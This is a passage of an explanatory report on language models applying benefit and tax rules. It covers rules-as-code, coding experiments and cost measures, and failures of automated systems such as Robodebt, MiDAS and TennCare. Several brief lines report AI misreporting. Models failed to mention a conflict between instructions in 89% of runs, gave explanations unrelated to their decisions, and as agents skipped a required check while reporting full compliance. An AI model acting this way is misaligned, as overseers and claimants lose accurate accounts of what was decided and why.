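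The case for discretion is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Whoever wrote the income limit may never have thought about late wages, and a refusal could leave a family short of food for a month. Posner and Saran argue that judges' willingness to bend rules prevents absurd results and helps maintain public confidence. They suggest leaving low-stakes, mechanical disputes to AI, with human judges able to review the results. DiSorbo and colleagues, who mostly want more flexible models, accept that strictness may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences.

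Most institutions would probably do better to have the model apply written exceptions after checking their conditions, and send everything else to whoever has the authority to decide. The model would send the director the family's claim with the payslips and a note that the extra $700 was late pay. This would take some of the director's time, and it would work only if the model recognised such cases and reported them. The restaurant experiment suggests that models can often recognise them. They seem less reliable at reporting them, since Pandey found that models didn't mention the conflict between the preference and the procedure in 89% of runs.

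## Can models turn written rules into working code?

Most of the systems described so far have a language model decide each case, so two identical claims can get different answers. An institution could instead have a model translate the rulebook into a program once, check the program, and then run it on every claim. The model might still misread a rule, but staff could find the mistake in the code before it affected anyone.

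Rules as code means publishing or maintaining official rules in a form that a computer can execute. A widely cited definition, from the OECD's 2020 report *Cracking the Code*, calls for an "official version" of the rules. Most government software doesn't meet that standard. An agency or contractor reads the law and writes a program that outsiders usually can't see. In March 2025, no US agency's benefits eligibility code was open source, according to Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report by Kennan, Singh and colleagues at Georgetown University.

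### Where the idea came from

People were turning written rules into code long before language models existed. In 1986, researchers translated the British Nationality Act into Prolog, a programming language that later tax benchmarks also used. France has calculated income tax with coded rules for decades. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) explains that the state writes most of these rules in its own language, M, and updates them every year. But the state had not released another 35,000 lines of the system, which made it hard for citizens to check whether the software followed the law.

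OpenFisca, an open-source platform that also began in France, lets anyone inspect tax and benefit rules written as code. In 2018 a New Zealand government team tried developing policy, legal text and code together, instead of coding a law after Parliament had passed it. New South Wales then issued its Community Gaming Regulation 2020 in both human-readable and machine-readable form. The regulation covers games run by charities and businesses, and *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) describes it as the state's first rules-as-code legislation.

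Supporters hope that coding rules will speed up decisions and also expose ambiguities. GovCMS's *Rules as Code (RaC)*, an Australian government page, says coding can reveal them before a rule takes effect.

### A short rule and its code

The invented household benefit shows how this can happen. The right-hand column uses simplified notation:

| Written rule | Coded form |
|---|---|
| The first $200 earned by each worker does not count as income. | `income = sum of max(0, wage - 200) for each worker` |
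| The income limit is $2,000 a month. | `default: limit = 2000` |
| If any member is over 60, the limit is $2,500. | `exception if any age > 60: limit = 2500` |
| A household qualifies if its income is at most the limit. | `qualifies = (income <= limit)` |

The limit is $2,000 by default, but the exception replaces it with $2,500 if the grandmother lives in the household. The program compares the two-worker household's countable income of $1,900 with whichever limit applies.

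Code for the third row must settle whether someone who is 60 and a half counts as over 60, which the written rule leaves open. Many readers would say that this person does, but `age > 60` excludes them if the program stores ages in whole years.

Catala, a programming language designed for legislation, has defaults and exceptions built in. Its creators, Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, put the code beside the legal text so that lawyers and programmers can check it together. In *Catala* (2021), they coded France's entire family benefits calculation and compared it with OpenFisca's version. The results differed because OpenFisca's programmers, working without AI, had missed an exception to the income cap, which doesn't apply to families with one child in overseas territories. OpenFisca fixed the mistake.

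### Four experiments with food assistance and Medicaid

Kennan and colleagues tested how much of this translation work language models could do for SNAP, the US food assistance programme once called food stamps, and Medicaid, which provides health cover to people on low incomes. They used GPT-4o, ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5, and Gemini 1.5 Flash. All three models are more than two years old, so the kinds of error they made are more informative than their scores.

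The first experiment tested how well three chatbots answer eligibility questions without being given the official manuals. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 5. The chatbots averaged 4.1 to 4.3 for giving current information about the right state, but only 2.8 to 3.0 for completeness. Completeness was lowest, averaging 2.0, when a question asked for all the eligibility criteria at once. The reviewers weren't experts in the states' policies, so these scores are approximate.

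In the second experiment, GPT-4o retrieved passages from state manuals and summarised the rules in a form that someone could turn into code. It gave 228 answers about six states' SNAP rules and six states' Medicaid rules. Average accuracy was above 4 for every state and programme, but average completeness never exceeded 3.2. When the researchers asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o listed people aged 53 to 59 and people already receiving SNAP, apparently because it mistook a passage about work programmes for the general rules. The documents were also hard to process. California's Medicaid plan, for example, included scanned pages with revoked policies crossed out in pen.

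In the third experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o a template listing the values that a program would need, such as the income limit for each family size, and had it fill them in for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. From memory, it got every income and asset limit wrong in all three states, but it did much better on rules that are the same nationwide, such as citizenship requirements. With retrieval, it got everything right except one category in each state.

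Georgia's error was about how long an approval lasts before the household must renew it. The researchers had left the relevant passage out of the document collection, and GPT-4o gave a wrong answer instead of leaving the value blank. This was still the most encouraging of the four results, but a person had already done some of the hardest work by deciding which values the program needed.

The fourth experiment asked for a complete Python program to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. GPT-4o received a policy excerpt that contained everything it needed, with one of three kinds of prompt:

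| Prompt | Did the program run? | Were its results correct? | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief instructions | Yes, but it could crash | No | Used the applicant's school status without ever asking for it |
| Detailed instructions in eight steps | Yes, more reliably | Partly | Fixed thresholds in the code, which made updates harder |
| Summary first, then an outline, then code | No | No | Lost conditions from one stage to the next |

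The detailed prompt instructed GPT-4o to list the inputs, work out how they relate, cover unusual cases and write tests. This prompt produced the best program, but a person still needed to correct the code.

The three-stage approach produced errors at every stage, although the researchers had expected it to help. The summary listed people aged 51 to 59 as having to register, and left out exemptions for poor health and for those caring for a child under six. The outline exempted all carers, regardless of whom they cared for. The final program crashed because it included no question about whether the applicant was the head of a household. The crash is the least worrying of these faults, because anyone who ran the program would notice it. If someone had fixed only the crash, the program could still have exempted the wrong people.

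The team generated one program from each kind of prompt and had no test cases written by policy experts, so the prompts can't be ranked with confidence.

The experiments were part of Policy2Code, a challenge for twelve teams from the United States and Canada. Other teams worked on eligibility screening, support for caseworkers and translation into code, for programmes that included disability, energy and veterans' benefits. The Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy* summarises the teams' findings up to September 2024. Public chatbots made many errors. Supplying policy documents improved the results, and adding a template improved them further. The organisers expected approaches with human review to do best in the near future and did not expect full automation soon. The summary contains no scores, and it doesn't independently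 confirm the Georgetown results because the groups that organised the challenge also ran those experiments.

### Tax cases as logic programs

Jurayj and colleagues provide much better measurements, using the 100 tax-amount cases from SARA. They connected models to a symbolic solver, a program that derives answers from formally written rules by fixed logical steps.

In one arrangement, the model read the statutes and the case, then translated both into Prolog. In the other, experts had already translated the statutes, and the model translated only the facts, with five similar cases and their expert translations as examples. A case counted as a refusal if the program produced no usable answer within 10 seconds.

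Each cell below gives the number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals:

| Model | Answers directly | Codes the rules and facts | Codes the facts, with expert-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
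| DeepSeek V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |

Expert-written rules and examples helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 most. Neither model was trained in long reasoning, but with this help both did about as well as much stronger models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hardly improved. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that reasoning models try to solve the case themselves instead of just copying its facts into the required form.

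When GPT-5 coded everything itself, its wrong answers fell from 24 to 13, but the solver refused 34 cases, which a person would have had to handle.

### What would the mistakes cost?

Jurayj and colleagues calculate the cost to a taxpayer with a formula. If the correct tax is y and the system's answer is ŷ, the cost is:

- ŷ − y if the answer is too high,
- 0.2 × (y − ŷ) if it is too low by more than $5,000 and by more than 10% of y,
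- $270 if the system refuses, and
- nothing otherwise.

In Alice's case, leaving out her son's exemption would cost about $720 in overpaid tax. Forgetting the unemployment tax would cost nothing, because her bill would be $1,804 too low, which isn't enough to trigger the penalty. The measure therefore assigns no cost to some serious misreadings of the law. It also leaves out the time and worry of dealing with a tax authority.

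The average cost per case was $47 when o3 coded the rules and facts, compared with about $6,400 when it answered directly. GPT-5 with expert-written rules had the lowest cost, about $16. The $47 and $16 figures are both far below the $270 cost of refusing every case.

A few very large errors can dominate these averages. With expert-written rules, GPT-4.1 got one more case right than GPT-5 but cost $248 per case. When GPT-4.1 had to reach the same answer twice, its wrong answers fell from eight to five and its cost fell to $40 per case. Refusals made up $38 of that, and wrong answers made up about $2, down from about $234.

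The same check raised GPT-5's cost to $29 per case. GPT-5 gave three fewer wrong answers, but this saved nothing by the researchers' measure, and the extra refusals cost $13.50 per case. Running a system twice is therefore worth paying for if the system occasionally makes enormous mistakes.

These figures would probably be worse for real tax law. SARA uses statutes edited to remove ambiguity, and its reference answers were calculated with the same expert-written Prolog used in the second arrangement, so those rules were correct by definition. An agency would have to check whether its own coded rules were correct.

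### What running the code guarantees

A program that follows fixed logical steps gives the same result whenever it receives the same facts. An auditor can also trace which rules produced the result. This is an advantage over a model's written explanation, which may cite a rule that had no influence on the decision.

But the program follows the code even when the code misstates the rule. Suppose the benefit program subtracts $200 once per household instead of once per worker. A tired clerk might make that mistake occasionally, but the program would make it for every household with two workers. Errors like this in live benefit systems have harmed claimants. The agency could at least correct the line once and rerun every affected case.

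Models can also record the facts of a case incorrectly. GPT-5 got nine tax cases wrong even with correct rules written by experts, so those errors must have come from how it recorded the facts.

Some published measures are weak evidence that code is correct. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8% of the code was syntactically valid. Code that follows Catala's grammar can still calculate the wrong tax. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of models used with solvers, found that translating rules into logic was the main bottleneck.

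Current models have little trouble writing code that runs, but finding out whether that code gets the law right is much harder. In *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) had four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, write several hundred programs in November 2026. Only 17 failed to load at first.

### How do researchers test coded rules?

The most direct way to test the code is to run it on cases with known answers. A rebuilt version of France's tax software passed all 476 usable official test cases for 2018. Another way is to compare two programs that different people wrote for the same rules. Catala's creators found a missing exception in OpenFisca this way.

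Researchers can also test the code for properties that must hold whatever the exact answer is. For the household benefit, a pay rise should never turn a refusal into an approval. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) has a code verifier review what a code generator writes, and repeats the process. This can catch dropped conditions, but if the generator and verifier rely on similar models, both may misread a rule in the same way.

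Shared misreadings are also a problem when a person writes the reference answers, because a program can score well by making the same mistakes as that person. Bae therefore compared programs with independent records. Korean listed companies state in their annual reports whether they count as small or medium-sized enterprises, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae collected 10,901 of these statements for 2015 to 2023 and also coded the rules by hand.

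The results for Gemini 3.8 Flash depend heavily on the comparison:

| What the model received | Agreement with Bae's coded rules | Agreement with company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions needed | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| A fixed list of the main provisions | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| No legal text | 93.9% | 86.6% |

The best programs look almost perfect when checked against Bae's rules, but they disagree with the company reports about one time in nine. Supplying the right provisions also helps only half as much when the programs are checked against the reports instead of the rules. Bae's own program matched the reports 89.1% of the time.

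The reports can also be wrong, because companies can misread the law or copy last year's statement. Bae's rules also leave out a test of whether a firm is independent of larger ones, and about 32% of sampled disagreements seemed to involve that test. The disagreements therefore don't show that the programs misread the law in 11% of cases.

Leaving out a single provision can greatly affect a program's results. A 2014 transitional provision let some firms keep their status after they had outgrown new size limits. For firms it covered in 2015, programs by Claude Opus 5.5 matched the company reports 93.5% of the time when the model had the provision and 34.8% when it did not.

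### Who decides what an unclear rule means?

The same provision is also ambiguous in a way that no test can resolve. At the time, Korean law normally gave a firm that outgrew the limits three more years of small-firm status. The provision denies this grace period to the firms it protects, but doesn't specify whether they could get it after the protection ended in March 2018. The two readings give different results for 189 of the company reports. In 130 of those, the company's statement fits the stricter reading, under which the firm never gets the grace period.

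A practising lawyer whom Bae consulted also preferred the stricter reading, but Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point. A programmer still has to choose one reading, and a benchmark based on that choice would mark the other as a mistake.

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, offer a way to find such questions without a reference answer:

1. Nine models each turned the same EU provision into a tree of yes-or-no conditions.
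2. Another model matched conditions that meant the same thing.
3. A solver found combinations of facts on which two trees reached different results.
4. Claude Opus 4.6 turned selected combinations into short scenarios for a legal expert to consider.

The study applied this method to ten provisions. In one scenario, police use an AI system that uses biometric data to sort people by race. The models split evenly on whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans this, and legal commentators disagree too. Trees with very similar structures still gave different results in many cases, so comparing two versions side by side isn't enough. The method can't find a mistake that every model makes, and some apparent disagreements may come from errors in the matching step.

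A solver can find an ambiguity, but someone with authority over the rule has to resolve it. For a benefits rule, that usually means the agency's policy officials and lawyers, whose decision a court can overrule. But programmers often resolve ambiguities themselves without anyone noticing. Bae cites research that found small interpretive choices of this kind in the code for French housing benefits.

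Leaving the job to lawyers doesn't remove the problem. Bae also describes a study in which legally trained people coded parts of Australia's Copyright Act, and their versions diverged unless they had first agreed on the key terms. Similarly, GovCMS reports that in the Australian government's own trials, meetings between developers and policy experts worked best because the two groups could talk through each problem until everyone was satisfied.

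Some rules are better coded only in part. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain procedures to remain entitled to offer them, but insurers need "justified substantial doubts" to reject a hospital that falls short. Over four years, the share of hospital sites below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%. A program could check whether a hospital met the minimum, then leave a person to decide whether there are grounds for such doubts.

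### Announcements and results in 2026

The best-known pilot in this area, the SNAP Policy Navigator, answers caseworkers' questions about cases rather than generating code. On May 8, 2026, Code for America (2026), a nonprofit that works on public-service technology, announced a partnership with Anthropic to build the Claude-based tool. The tool draws on federal regulations, selections from state manuals, policy directives and other documents (GovExec, 2026).

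The announcement promises accurate, up-to-date answers and faster decisions, but it gives no measurements. GovTech describes the project as a pilot. Code for America's *Our Anthropic partnership* calls the Navigator the partnership's first pilot and reports no results, so it is too early to say whether caseworkers make fewer mistakes with the tool. No agency appears to have published an evaluation of eligibility code written by a language model.

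The closest measured results come from Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), which tests general-purpose models on 459 SNAP scenarios. SNAP experts checked the marking criteria. The June 2026 study compared four conditions and averaged the results across models:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| One reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation with follow-up questions | 52.7% | 58.4% |

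Letting models ask questions helped far more than letting them search, probably because a first question rarely contains all the facts the rules require. As of October 12, 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 76.9% when it could do both.

These scores don't measure the Navigator, which has official documents and serves trained staff instead of the public. But they suggest that its evaluators should test questions about a local office's procedures, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. The SNAP experts found that models consistently struggled with these questions. State manuals and websites often don't include such details, so the Navigator could retrieve every document it has and still lack the answer.

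## What have automated benefits systems got wrong?

Governments automated benefits decisions long before language models existed, so the best-documented failures involve conventional software. A single misapplied rule can affect a whole programme, often for years. Inquiries, courts and auditors have examined several of these systems.

### A year's pay divided by 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme was meant to recover welfare overpayments dating as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found in July 2023 that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", and that this method was neither accurate nor lawful.

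Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Robodebt instead averaged the person's annual pay across the year's fortnights and compared that average with what the person had reported while on benefits.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13, correctly reporting no income. The system divides their annual pay of A$26,000 by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so it records A$13,000 of undeclared income that never existed. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight (a simplified version of a real income test), the person would appear to owe A$450 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,850 in total.

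The mistake is easy to overlook because the total for the year is correct. Averaging understates this person's income in the half of the year when they are working and overstates it in the half when they are claiming benefits. These errors don't cancel out, because only the overstatement affects their benefits.

Averaging income would be accurate for someone with the same pay all year, but many people claim benefits because their pay has stopped or varies. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme's data for the commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that averaging works especially badly for students, since the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

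Australia's robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The Australian Government's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

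The government had plenty of warning. By the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual appeals. But each decision settled only one person's debt, and the government kept using the method for everyone else.

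When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the amount the government had actually collected at about A$751 million, from some 381,000 people. The government refunded the money and paid an additional A$112 million. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The commission made 57 recommendations, including the creation of a body empowered to monitor automated decisions (The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*).

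### Automatic accusations of fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to automatically accuse people of fraud. It flagged 53,633 cases between October 2013 and August 2015. When the state reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 20,965, or 93% (Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017)).

The 93% covers only the cases that the state reviewed first, though people often quote it as the error rate of the whole system. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed more than 62,000 fraud cases and reversed about 44,000, or roughly 70%. It was refunding $20.8 million, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). None of the people in these cases had appealed, so without the review the false findings would have stood.

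Staff involvement helped less than one might expect. The agency also reviewed cases that the computer had identified but staff had worked on, and it reversed 6,872 of the first 14,454, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)). This is about half the reversal rate for the fully automatic cases, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

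In 72% of those reversals, or about 4,900 cases, the agency had averaged a person's quarterly wages. This was essentially the Robodebt mistake, and staff had not caught it. Even a correct calculation would have shown only an overpayment. Fraud also requires intent, which a mismatch between two wage figures can't prove.

Many people also couldn't tell what they were accused of. In April 2016 the state's auditor general found that the agency needed to explain its accusations better, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

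### Rules that changed on the way into code

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron reports that programmers translating Colorado's benefits rules into software put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One denied Medicaid to people with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law imposed.

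Citron argues that programmers inevitably change rules when they code them, and that the public, elected officials and courts can't review those changes. "Inevitably" may be too strong for a simple threshold, but it fits rules that leave details unspecified, like the "over 60" test in the invented household benefit.

In 2008 Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million over errors in processing food stamps, according to a case study by the Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026). The study also describes how a moderately complex application in the state's automated benefits system could take a county worker through 80 screens, with some data copied by hand from one to another. The Colorado Center on Law and Policy (2020) was still reporting system errors, such as out-of-date financial information and wrong deadlines for replies.

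In Arkansas, the dispute was about a rule the state had introduced without properly telling people. Some disabled people on Medicaid receive help at home with tasks such as bathing and dressing. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state began using an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and the group largely determined the hours.

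People who sued Arkansas said the algorithm had cut their care hours by an average of 43%. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favour (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*). In May 2018 a judge found that the state had not given the public adequate notice and barred it from using the algorithm until it had properly adopted a rule. The programme served about 8,800 people at the time (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018)).

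These rulings don't establish how often the algorithm was wrong. The 43% comes from the people who sued, and others gained hours. A correct answer is also hard to define, because no rule fixes how much help a person needs with bathing. But an agency should at least be able to explain its own method. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a guide by the plaintiffs' lawyers, reports that the director of the responsible division and senior staff testified that they did not understand the 16-page algorithm.

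The state couldn't simply go back to having nurses set the hours. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that the federal Medicaid agency called "professional discretion" too subjective and said it had approved no alternative to the algorithm. Consistency matters because two nurses might give the same person very different numbers of hours. A formula removes that variation, but it also means no nurse is there to notice when the result makes no sense.

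### How Tennessee overlooked whole categories

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial about TennCare, Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which covers about 1.7 million people. In 2019 the state launched an eligibility system built by the consulting firm Deloitte. It ran each person's data through coded rules and could make decisions without human involvement. In August 2024 the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that TennCare had violated Medicaid law, the constitutional right to due process and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

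Tennessee has more than 40 categories of Medicaid eligibility, and a person needs to fit only one. A system can therefore apply one category's rules correctly and still wrongly end someone's coverage.

Michael Hill, for example, belonged to a category for people who became disabled before age 22 and later lost a federal disability payment called SSI because they began to receive Social Security. The rules for this category exclude that Social Security income. When TennCare moved its data to the new system, Hill ended up in a different category for former SSI recipients, which excludes only certain increases in Social Security. The system therefore counted too much of his income, found him over the limit and began to end his coverage.

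Hill's sister appealed in May 2019, and in June lawyers sent TennCare evidence of which category he belonged in. TennCare cut off his coverage during the appeal, restored it in October after the lawyers intervened, and did not put him in the right category until April 2020.

Other people lost coverage because the system had wrong information about them. TennCare merged DiJuana Davis's family with another because both had the same case number in an older system. It sent requests for information to the wrong address. When nobody replied, the system ended coverage for Davis and her five children, and Davis couldn't have an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare had no way to identify the other families it had grouped wrongly, so it relied on them to appeal or apply again.

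Carlissa Caudill, who had severe lung disease, qualified for coverage automatically because she received SSI. The system failed to recognise this, and TennCare's questionnaire had no question about it. She went without coverage for two months and avoided treatment that her doctor had ordered.

TennCare argued that its system tested people for every category, and blamed the errors on inaccurate data, workers' mistakes or other defects. The court rejected this defence. A system can run a category's test on everyone and still never find the category's members if it doesn't load the data that identify them. TennCare didn't properly load the markers for two of the disability-related categories until April 2023, four years after the launch.

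### Notices and appeals that didn't help

TennCare's letters made these mistakes harder to challenge. Each one said that TennCare had considered the person for different kinds of coverage, which the court found misleading because the system could not reliably assess some categories. Until December 2022, the only legal citation in letters ending coverage was to the entire 95-page chapter of eligibility rules. More than 179,000 people received a letter with this citation. The official in charge admitted that federal law required a more specific citation, but said that other changes to the system had seemed more urgent.

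Hill's letter shows why a specific citation matters. It said his income was too high for the kind of Medicaid he could get, but it didn't name the category. If it had cited the rule behind the decision, his sister or a lawyer could have seen at once that the rule was for the wrong category.

Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals about ending or renewing coverage. It resolved 74,629 (84%) in the person's favour without a hearing. Some of these people had probably just sent in missing documents, so the figure isn't an error rate for the software. It also leaves out everyone who didn't appeal. Still, first decisions that change this often on appeal are a poor basis for ending someone's health coverage.

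TennCare held no hearing for another 5,767 appeals that had been neither withdrawn nor resolved in the person's favour. It refused hearings to people who it thought had not identified a factual mistake, and Caudill lost her first appeal this way. Under this policy, people had to find an error in a decision whose reasons TennCare had not properly explained. The court held that the policy was unlawful.

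The plaintiffs failed to prove some of their claims, including that a letter must explain why someone doesn't qualify under each of the 40 or so categories. The ruling also left the remedy open. In September 2024 the court confirmed that the ruling was not a final judgment and that the two sides would first try mediation.

Similar problems have continued elsewhere. *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) reports that Michigan denied Medicaid to Marie Noon, a former bank manager, in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system, although she was eligible. It took months of effort to get the decision reversed. The article also reports that states are now making many changes to such systems to comply with President Trump's tax and domestic policy law. Each change could introduce a new error in how a rule is coded.

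### When officials apply a harsh rule consistently

Tens of thousands of parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal faced false accusations of fraud and demands to repay thousands of euros. An algorithm played a part, but much of the damage came from a harsh reading of the law that officials and courts applied consistently for years.

The algorithm was a risk model trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. It used several dozen indicators to select applications for staff to check by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and in 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found its use discriminatory. The model affected which applicants officials checked, but not what a family owed if the check found a problem.

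How much a family had to repay depended on the law, which officials and judges read as "all or nothing". Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year, the state pays €10,000 of it, and the family can prove payments of only €11,500. A proportionate approach would reduce the allowance in line with the missing €500, so the family would repay about €417. Under the all-or-nothing approach, it would have to repay the full €10,000.

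Small gaps in the paperwork could have the same effect. In a 2011 case, a parent's agreement with a childminder didn't state the hourly price, the number of hours or how long it would last. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, held that the parent had no right to the allowance at all. In 2016 it ruled explicitly that the tax office had no power to consider a parent's proven costs or personal circumstances.

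The Dutch parliamentary inquiry's report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), traces this partly to a decision made before the benefit began. In 2004 the Council of State's advisers recommended a hardship clause, which would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the tax office had so many benefits to pay that it needed to process them mechanically, and exceptions would interfere with that. Parliament then passed the law without the clause.

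Fixing the model and fixing the law would have solved different problems. If officials had picked families to check at random, they would not have discriminated by nationality in choosing them, but a selected family with €500 missing would still have owed €10,000. A proportionate rule would have spared that family most of its debt, but non-Dutch applicants would still have faced more checks.

Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents before investigating them individually. They readily classed parents as having acted with malice or gross negligence, which barred them from a personal repayment plan. Neither the model nor the all-or-nothing reading required officials to do these things.

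In October 2019 the Dutch Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the existing Childcare Act and held that the tax office could grant an allowance in proportion to the costs a parent had paid. The court later apologised for taking a strict line for too long (Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021)). A second inquiry, in 2024, also blamed the cabinet and parliament, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024).

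This history complicates the idea of faithful application. Until October 2019, an official who followed the court's rulings had to demand full repayment. A language model that interpreted those rulings correctly would have done the same, perhaps more consistently. A model given only the text of the Act could not have detected that the required outcome had changed.

### Five kinds of error

The cases involve five recurring errors, and most of the systems made more than one:

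| Error | Clearest examples |
|---|---|
| Wrong rule encoded | Averaged income in Australia and Michigan; invented income limits for cancer patients in Colorado |
| Wrong facts | Merged families in Tennessee; old financial data in Colorado |
| Missing exception | Disability-related categories in Tennessee |
| Reversed burden of proof | Australians had to disprove debts based on an average |
| No usable appeal | Tennessee's 95-page citation and refused hearings; unclear accusations in Michigan |

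The table omits the all-or-nothing rule because officials were applying the law as the highest court interpreted it. They would have scored perfectly on an accuracy test based on that court's rulings.

The errors also made each other worse. Averaging was disastrous in Australia because the government treated the average as proof of a debt and left people to find payslips that could be several years old. It could have been harmless if officials had used the average only to choose which cases to investigate, then asked employers for the real figures. Similarly, a wrong category in Tennessee would have done less harm if the letter had named it.

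### What would language models change?

Some agencies are already trying AI for this work. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues mention a state that claims its system "taught itself" all of its eligibility rules and cleared a huge backlog in one month. Tennessee's software could also decide applications overnight, so speed isn't evidence of accuracy. None of the rulings, audits and inquiries described above examined a language model, so any comparison has to rely on the tests in earlier sections.

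Language models could reduce some factual errors. Conventional software needs the right value in the right field, and overworked staff may not check elsewhere. When a TennCare employee didn't find the marker for Patrick Guyton's disability category in its usual place, TennCare told him that his coverage would soon end. His mother then wrote on a form that he qualified and attached his care plan, but TennCare overlooked this too. A model could read such documents in seconds and flag the conflict.

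The safest use of a language model would be to check a case before an agency ends a benefit. If the model finds a possible ground for eligibility, a person reviews the case. Otherwise, the ordinary process continues. A false alarm then takes some staff time, and a missed error leaves the claimant no worse off than without the check, provided that staff don't treat the model's finding nothing as proof that the decision is right.

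Models could also write clearer letters. Hill's letter could have named the category, the limit and the income the system had counted, instead of a 95-page chapter. But Arunkumar found that models often leave out some of the grounds for a refusal. They can also give reasons that had no influence on the decision. A letter would be more reliable if the model only explained a record of the rules the software had applied.

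Language models could easily repeat other errors. A model that writes eligibility code can encode a wrong rule, as Colorado's programmers did, and in the experiments with SNAP and Medicaid rules, GPT-4o dropped several exemptions. A model that decides cases directly can also miss an exception. Agents that skip a required check and then report full compliance make the same error as TennCare, which sent letters assuring people of a review that had not properly taken place.

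A model that read the file better would have made little difference to the Davis family. Even if every document in the merged file had been genuine and the model's reasoning sound, the address would still have belonged to someone else. A model also wouldn't change who bears the burden of proof. If a government treats an unexplained discrepancy as a debt, cheaper software only lets it send more demands for payment.

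With language models, two people with the same facts may also get different answers, a problem that conventional software mostly avoids. The difference could come from chance, from how each person worded their letter, or from a new version of the model. Robodebt's errors were at least predictable, so once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt that depended on it.

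Random errors are much harder to trace. Suppose 1,000 families with identical facts should all qualify, and a model has a 3% chance of wrongly refusing each one. About 30 families lose the benefit, and no faulty line of code explains the refusals. If the agency reruns all the cases, the model will again refuse about 30 families, but if the errors are independent, only about one family will be refused both times. Accepting only answers that agree across repeated runs, as Jurayj and colleagues tried with tax cases, would catch most of these random errors, but not a misreading that the model repeats every time.

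## What goes wrong when AI helps decide which rules to drop?

Since 2025, US agencies have been using language models to help choose which regulations to repeal. Unlike a waiver, which changes the outcome of one case, a repeal changes the outcome for everyone the rule covered, and nobody gets a refusal letter they could appeal. The best-documented attempt was at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD).

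The tool, SweetREX, came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration set up in January 2025, at first under Elon Musk, to cut spending and regulation. It was named after Christopher Sweet, a DOGE staff member, and DOGE described it in slides it showed HUD as an "AI solution for regulation extermination". FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that Democracy Forward, a legal nonprofit critical of the administration, obtained the slides and the instructions for staff through public records requests.

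### From statute to repeal notice

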